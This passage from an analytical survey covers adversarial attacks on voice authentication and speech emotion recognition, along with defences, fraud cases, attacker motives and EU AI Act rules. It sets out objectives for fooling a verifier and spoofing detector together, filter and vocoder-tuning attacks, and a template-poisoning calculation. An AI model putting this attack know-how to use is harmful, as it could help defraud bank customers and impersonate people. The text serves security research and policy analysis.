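can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. The system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so in practice the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

The radius is small for audio. If the noise has σ = 0.01 on the scale from −1 to 1, about the strength used in the AudioPure experiment, and the model gives the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies, then R = 0.01 × 2.33 = 0.0233. In a four-second clip of 64,000 samples, a perturbation that moves every sample by ε has an L2 norm of 253ε. The guarantee therefore covers ε up to about 0.00009, or three steps of a 16-bit file. Bai and colleagues' attacks moved samples by up to 30 steps, and FAKEBOB by about 66. Covering 30 steps would take noise ten times stronger, which would be louder than most speech. In a longer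 clip, the guarantee covers an even smaller ε, because the same ε gives a larger norm.

Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, applied smoothing to speaker recognition. The guarantee covers only the L2 norm, but they found that smoothing also worked well against attacks that limit the change to each sample. This was only a test result, so stronger attacks might still succeed. Smoothing works only if the underlying model copes with noise, so the researchers fine-tuned theirs for an extra round.

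A system can add the noise to the waveform or to features such as the mel spectrogram, and the guarantee covers changes to whichever one received it. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that smoothing the features can produce better-looking numbers that don't measure robustness to changes in the sound. Processing after the noise is added can also change the size of the perturbation by orders of magnitude. The paper recommends that researchers report the radius relative to the signal and state where they added the noise and how they set the volume, because certified radii can't be compared without these details.

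### Anti-spoofing as a second gate

Some voice systems also run an anti-spoofing detector and accept a recording only if

s(x) ≥ θ and d(x) ≥ τ

where d is the detector's score for live human speech and τ is its threshold. This helps less than one might hope against an adversarial example made from a real recording, because the speech in it is human. If the attacker plays it aloud, the detector can look for traces of the loudspeaker, but a file sent straight to the service has none. Physical tricks can also defeat such checks. Kamel and colleagues mention people getting past voice recognition or liveness detection by speaking through a PVC pipe.

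More often, the attacker starts from a synthetic copy of the victim's voice, which may already satisfy the verifier, and alters it to satisfy the detector. To attack both gates together, one can minimise

max(θ − s(x + δ), 0) + c · max(τ − d(x + δ), 0)

where c weights the two goals and each term disappears once the recording passes that gate.

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, altered the speech with a filter h instead of adding a perturbation:

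x′ = h ∗ x

Such a filter acts the same way throughout a clip, like a fixed equaliser setting. It has only a few coefficients and works on clips of any length, so the attacker can prepare one filter for each kind of synthetic speech and reuse it. It raised detectors' error rates about tenfold, even when the attacker had no access to the detector, while preserving speech quality and the speaker's voice. Panariello and colleagues could also tune it to defeat a detector and verifier working together. Combined systems resisted the attack better when their detector used a self-supervised network, whether or not the attacker knew the model.

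Malacopula, a 2024 attack that Dar and colleagues cite, targets the verifier. It uses a generalised Hammerstein model, which in its standard form filters several powers of the signal and adds up the results:

x′ = h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ x² + … + hₖ ∗ xᵏ

The higher powers of the signal introduce distortion that an ordinary filter can't produce, which gives the attacker more ways to change the sound. The ASVspoof 5 collection includes filtered clips for testing detectors against this kind of attack. A detector that does well on ordinary deepfakes may do much worse on these clips.

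An attacker can also build the deception into the speech generator. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, fine-tuned the vocoder, the part of a speech synthesiser that produces the waveform. They added a term to its usual loss:

L = L_vocoder + λ · average of −log(1 − D(x))

where D(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that x is synthetic. The detectors' equal error rates rose as follows, with an asterisk where the vocoder had trained against that detector:

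| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Tuned against RawNet2 | 39.1%* | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Tuned against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9%* | 43.3%* | 23.3% |

AASIST had been by far the best detector and was not used in the tuning, yet its error rate rose more than twentyfold. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The tuning also improved sound quality in listening tests, and it leaves no separate perturbation for a purifier to remove.

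The result is less general than it appears, because all three detectors were trained on synthetic speech from a single synthesiser. The tuning may mainly have removed artefacts specific to that synthesiser. A detector trained on many synthesisers, or on the tuned speech, could well detect it. Cui and colleagues also didn't check whether the tuned speech would pass a speaker verifier.

### Gender and emotion

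Nearly all work on defences protects speaker recognition. For gender, the closest result comes from *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), which uses gender only to help identify the speaker. A typical speaker-identification system returns the nearest enrolled voice without a probability, which makes it awkward to certify. The paper therefore adds a smoothed classifier that determines the speaker's gender before the system identifies the speaker. This increased certified accuracy, the share of recordings for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. No published work appears to test a defence against attacks meant to change the gender label, although smoothing should be easy to apply to a two-label classifier.

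Defences for emotion recognition have had a little more attention. Besides Gao and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2020) and Mousavi and colleagues (2026) proposed defences, as well as gradient attacks on emotion models. The purifiers and detectors described above were built and tested for speaker recognition, and they may not work as well for emotion. Bai and colleagues trained their noise to preserve the speaker's identity, so it may erase cues to mood. Noise of a fixed strength also disturbs quiet speech more than loud speech, and sad speech tends to be quieter than angry speech. A purifier that adds such noise might therefore cause an emotion model to make most of its new mistakes on sad speakers, even without an attack.

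## What is at stake for voice biometrics and affective computing

The harm these attacks can do depends on where organisations rely on voice models and what else they check. A verifier that accepts one impostor in eleven is a serious problem for a bank that checks only the voice, but a smaller one for a bank that also asks for a passcode.

### Where a voice still opens an account

A major use of voice biometrics is verifying callers by phone. Australia's tax office still enrols callers' voiceprints and checks them on later calls, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). At Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, callers with a voiceprint don't need a PIN or have to answer security questions, according to the Australian Government Architecture, a government website.

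Some banks are still introducing the technology. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, a small American lender, announced in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that voice authentication would replace security questions or a password from the beginning of 2026. The Irish bank AIB is more cautious, and its staff may still ask security questions while it phases the system in, according to *What is Voice ID?*. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service dealt with a customer who wanted to know why Halifax would not offer him voice recognition. The ombudsman described it as one of several ways the bank can verify callers, and not suitable for everyone.

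Kamel and colleagues add phone unlocking, smart homes, and access control in law enforcement and the courts. They also distinguish active systems, which ask the user to speak a phrase, from passive ones, which check the voice during an ordinary conversation. With a passive system on a bank's telephone line, a staff member is usually listening too.

Amazon, a large supplier of voice biometrics, has withdrawn from the market. It launched Connect Voice ID for call centres in 2021, stopped taking new customers in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant, blamed a lack of expertise and investment, so the withdrawal is not evidence that attackers had defeated the product's security. Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, another voice-security company.

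NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give the clearest official advice: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The guidelines apply to US government systems, not to banks. Agencies may use other biometrics, such as a face or fingerprint, but only together with a physical authenticator (something the user has), and they must always offer an alternative. NIST gives several reasons for limiting biometrics in general. For example, false match rates don't account for deliberate impersonation, and biometric characteristics aren't secret, because others can often obtain them online.

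NIST also requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000, measured on impostors who make no special effort. The accurate verifier that Borodin and colleagues built in 2026 wrongly accepts about one impostor in 285 at its equal-error threshold, which is about 35 times the NIST limit. A stricter threshold would lower that rate, but the system would then reject more genuine customers.

At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called accepting a voiceprint as authentication "a crazy thing to still be doing" and said that AI had "fully defeated" it, as Fortune (2025) reported. "Fully" overstates the published results, since clones don't pass every time. But a bank can't rely on a check that a determined caller might pass on the second or third attempt. A person quoted in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* recommends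 keeping biometrics but combining them with something the customer knows and something the customer has. NIST takes much the same view of faces and fingerprints, though not of voices.

### Cloning is usually easier

In February 2023, the reporter Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his voice to get into his own Lloyds Bank account, where he could see his balance and recent transactions. He had uploaded five minutes of speech to a free ElevenLabs service and made some adjustments, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. A Guardian journalist got into their own account with Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, in a similar way, but also needed a customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database. Such numbers are a weak second factor because they tend to appear on letters and forms.

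Neither reporter had to know anything about the recogniser. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* reports that this is true of voice cloning in general. In the survey's 2023 tests, attacks built with full knowledge of one model failed on commercial voice assistants, which resisted attacks better than the researchers had expected. Cloning tools and assistants have both changed since then, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

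A cloner does need a recording of the victim. Hwang and colleagues argue that this is often hard to get, because privacy rules restrict the storage of raw voice data and many systems keep only embeddings. That may protect recordings at the bank, but a cloner could still use the victim's podcast, social media posts or voicemail greeting. The attack by Hwang and colleagues needs scores but no recording, so it is more worrying for people who have never spoken in public. It could also suit a criminal who wants to try thousands of accounts and can't collect a voice sample for each.

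Attacks that rely on transfer, such as QFA2SR and parrot training, don't have this advantage. Anyone with the speech these attacks require can clone the target's voice instead, unless an anti-spoofing system or a person nearby would detect the clone.

Cloning can also be the better choice for an attacker when a person is listening. Suppose a man calls a bank and uses a perturbation to pass as a female customer. The verifier may accept him, but the employee on the line hears a man and sees a woman's name on the screen. A clone of the customer's voice would arouse less suspicion.

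The known frauds follow the same pattern. Kamel and colleagues describe a British energy executive who sent €220,000 to a fake supplier in 2019 after hearing a copy of his German chief executive's voice, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call with synthetic versions of colleagues. An employee of the password company LastPass received a fake message from the chief executive but wasn't deceived. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* described how an entrepreneur lost several million francs through a two-week series of calls imitating a trusted business partner.

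In all of these frauds, the voice was meant to deceive a person, and none used a perturbation. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the threat to voice authentication "is no longer theoretical", but their fraud cases didn't involve a voice recogniser, and they mention adversarial audio only as a demonstration.

A successful perturbation attack on a bank's voice check might leave little trace. The bank's log would show an accepted customer, and an investigator who replayed the call would hear a stranger's voice and some noise, which could look like an ordinary false acceptance. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A better reason to expect few cases is that criminals already have an easier method that works on both people and machines.

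### When the voice has to sound the same

Near-identical audio matters most to people who want a listener to hear their real voice while a machine fails to recognise it. Suppose a bank compares every caller with a watchlist of known fraudsters. An employee might notice if a fraudster on the list used an audible voice changer, but with a quiet perturbation the caller would sound normal. The caller would also only need to evade recognition, which is easier than impersonating someone. But a live call leaves no time to optimise a perturbation for each sentence, so the caller would need a universal perturbation or a fast generator. The perturbation would also have to survive a telephone codec, which none of the speaker-recognition experiments described earlier tested.

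In forensic work, an examiner may compare an offender's recording with a suspect's by computing a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(score | same speaker) / P(score | different speakers)

A perturbation that lowers the similarity score also lowers this ratio, so the evidence could point away from the real speaker. The speaker could add it before publishing a threat or a ransom message. But an examiner who also listens would hear two similar voices and see a score for two different people, and could then run a second system, to which the perturbation might well not transfer. Framing an innocent person would be harder still. The score would match the innocent person while the voice remained the offender's, and the attacker would have to hope that nobody listened carefully. (Strangers' voices are hard to compare, as the crowd study of FAKEBOB showed, so this hope is not absurd.)

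An altered recording could also corrupt a database. Somebody who checks a new entry by ear would find the right person speaking, while the stored embedding pointed elsewhere. Systems that update themselves offer another way in. NIST allows the biometric systems it covers to use samples from logins to keep their stored templates current, and a voice system could do the same. Let v be the victim's stored embedding and e that of an attacker's accepted recording, both of length 1. If the system makes the new template

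v′ = 0.9v + 0.1e, rescaled to length 1,

then a recording that had just passed with a similarity of 0.50 would score 0.58 the next time and 0.64 the time after that. The real customer's score might hardly change at first, so the customer would have no reason to complain. These figures are invented, but they show why a system should not learn from every recording it accepts.

In the remaining case, a listener knows the attacker. An employee who wants to use a colleague's voice-locked device in a shared office can't speak in that colleague's voice without drawing attention. The employee's own voice over the sound of running water would draw less.

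### Who would attack an emotion model

Affective computing is the design of systems that recognise or respond to people's emotions. Facchinetti and colleagues describe five harms that attacks on such systems could cause. A company might mistake an irritated customer for a happy one, a clinic might miss a patient's depression, and a virtual assistant might answer in the wrong tone. The police might take a truthful suspect for a liar, and an employer might take a nervous candidate for a hostile one. These examples are hypothetical, and the researchers don't explain who would alter the audio or why, though both differ considerably between uses.

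**Call centres.** Facchinetti and colleagues cite early research on using emotion to prioritise voice messages and choose a suitable agent. If angry callers get faster service, a caller gains by being labelled angry. The caller could add a perturbation on their own phone, but sounding angry is much easier, so the perturbation would only help someone who wanted faster service while staying polite to the agent. A contractor whose pay depends on customers' recorded satisfaction has a stronger motive. It also has more opportunity, because it holds thousands of calls and can test them repeatedly on the analysis software. A systematic shift in the labels could affect bonuses or contracts, though a single wrong label would matter little.

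**Mental-health screening.** Researchers have used acoustic measurements as markers of depression and suicide risk. The patient controls the phone, and so is the person most able to alter the audio. A patient might want to hide depression from an employer or insurer, or to exaggerate it to get help sooner, and could do either without software by acting or giving false answers. An outsider would gain little from an attack, but the harm could be grave if a clinic relied on the model and missed a patient at risk. The attacks described earlier targeted labels such as "angry" and "sad" on short clips, so it is uncertain how well they would work on a clinical model.

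In hiring, a candidate who records an interview at home is in the best technical position of any attacker, because they control the file, have time to prepare it, and don't have to play it through a loudspeaker. The candidate wants the model to assign a label such as "calm" or "enthusiastic" while a recruiter who watches the recording hears nothing unusual. The perturbation still has to transfer to an unknown model, probably at the first attempt. If it does, a worse candidate may get the job. Making a nervous candidate seem hostile, as in the earlier example, would require somebody else to get hold of the recording.

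**Driver monitoring.** Some researchers have combined acoustic features with the driver's words to monitor the driver's mental state, so that the car could trigger safety measures. An adversarial sound would have to reach the microphone in a noisy cabin. A professional driver might want to avoid alerts that an employer can see, though not talking would be easier than an attack. A saboteur could hide a perturbation in music played over the car's loudspeakers. A wrong label could mean a missed warning or a needless intervention at speed, so the physical danger is greater than in a call centre.

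In most of these settings, speakers can already mislead the model by changing how they speak. An adversarial perturbation gives an attacker a further advantage only when a person is also listening, or when someone other than the speaker controls the recording.

Emotion recognition has led to regulatory action even without an attack. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached data protection law by analysing the voices of employees and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

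### What EU law requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, "except where the use is intended for medical or safety reasons" (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as voice, but not from written text. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly in its guidelines. The medical exception covers certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing fraud or protecting property.

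The guidelines count recruitment as part of "the workplace". *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists tracking call-centre employees' anger as prohibited. The law firm CMS notes that tracking the customers on the same calls falls outside the ban. Employers may use emotion recognition tools for personal training if they withhold the results from staff who make personnel decisions, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

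| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Tracking call-centre employees' emotions | banned since 2 February 2025 |
| Assessing job applicants' emotions | banned since 2 February 2025 |
| Watching employees for stress or burnout | medical exception does not apply |
| Therapy with a certified medical device | exempt from the ban |
| Tracking call-centre customers' emotions | allowed, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
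| Detecting a driver's or pilot's fatigue | not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |

The ban's boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that infers emotions but whose main purpose is something else, such as transcribing meetings. A call-centre system that analyses customers may also pick up employees, and the guidelines call only for safeguards and no tracking of the employees.

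Emotion recognition systems not covered by the ban count as high-risk and must be robust. The European Commission's *Article 15* names adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them, and must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts analysing its customers' emotions in 2026 could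 therefore keep using the same design without ever meeting the robustness duty.

The amendment also deems some products to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Article 15 sets no limit on ε and prescribes no attack, so the amount of testing against adversarial audio will depend on the standards. Depending on the attack chosen, a provider using the plain-noise defence that Bai and colleagues tested could report an equal error rate of 3.8%, against an attacker unaware of the defence, or 41.6%, against one aware of it. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), identify shortcomings in the provisions and call for standards and benchmarks that connect the legal terms to machine-learning research.

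The AI Act's requirement that developers consider adversarial examples largely doesn't cover voice authentication. The high-risk biometric category includes remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, but not systems that only confirm that callers are who they claim to be. From December 2027, the requirement will apply to a company developing new software to detect whether a bank's customers are annoyed, but not to one developing the voice check that protects their money.

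### Harden the models or question them

Facchinetti and colleagues see the attacks' success as a reason to build more robust emotion models, since people may come to depend on them in mental-health care and other sensitive areas. EU lawmakers put more weight on the weaknesses of emotion recognition itself. Recital 44 of the AI Act, which explains the ban, cites doubts about the technology's scientific basis, as well as its limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. The EU's data protection authorities had called the practice "highly undesirable" and wanted it generally prohibited, except for purposes such as health and research.

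Robustness and validity are separate properties of an emotion recognition model. A model is robust if it gives the same answer for x and x + δ, and valid if that answer matches what the speaker feels. A model that labels every recording "neutral" is perfectly robust but useless. Training on altered recordings can only teach a model to reproduce its labels more consistently, even if those labels reflect what an actor intended or what two out of three annotators happened to choose, rather than what the speaker felt.

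Ordinary mistakes and adversarial attacks also differ in scale. The best emotion model that Mousavi and colleagues tested was right on 71% of unaltered clips. At that rate, a call centre with 10,000 calls a day would mislabel about 2,900 of them without any attack. If one caller in a thousand used a perturbation that always worked, that would add about seven errors. If all errors were about equally harmful, attacks would have to be very common before they mattered more than ordinary mistakes. In uses such as suicide screening, where some errors are much more harmful than others, a few deliberate errors could outweigh many random ones.

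Fragility also has some bearing on validity. If a faint hiss can change a model's output from "angry" to "sad", the model must be using something other than what listeners hear as anger. It may still measure something real, since classifiers of handwritten digits are fragile too, and the differences between digits are real. Doubts about emotion recognition have to rest on evidence about emotion, such as how well a voice reveals what a person feels across cultures and situations, which attack experiments can't provide.

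Hardening also favours whoever operates the model. It protects a clinic against tampering, but it also protects a company against customers who alter their voices to keep their mood from being recorded. Before paying for robustness, a buyer should know that the label is accurate enough to act on and that somebody has the means and motive to change it. A clinical screening tool might one day meet both conditions. Neither is clearly true at present for software that scores callers' moods, and better defences would not fix most of its errors.
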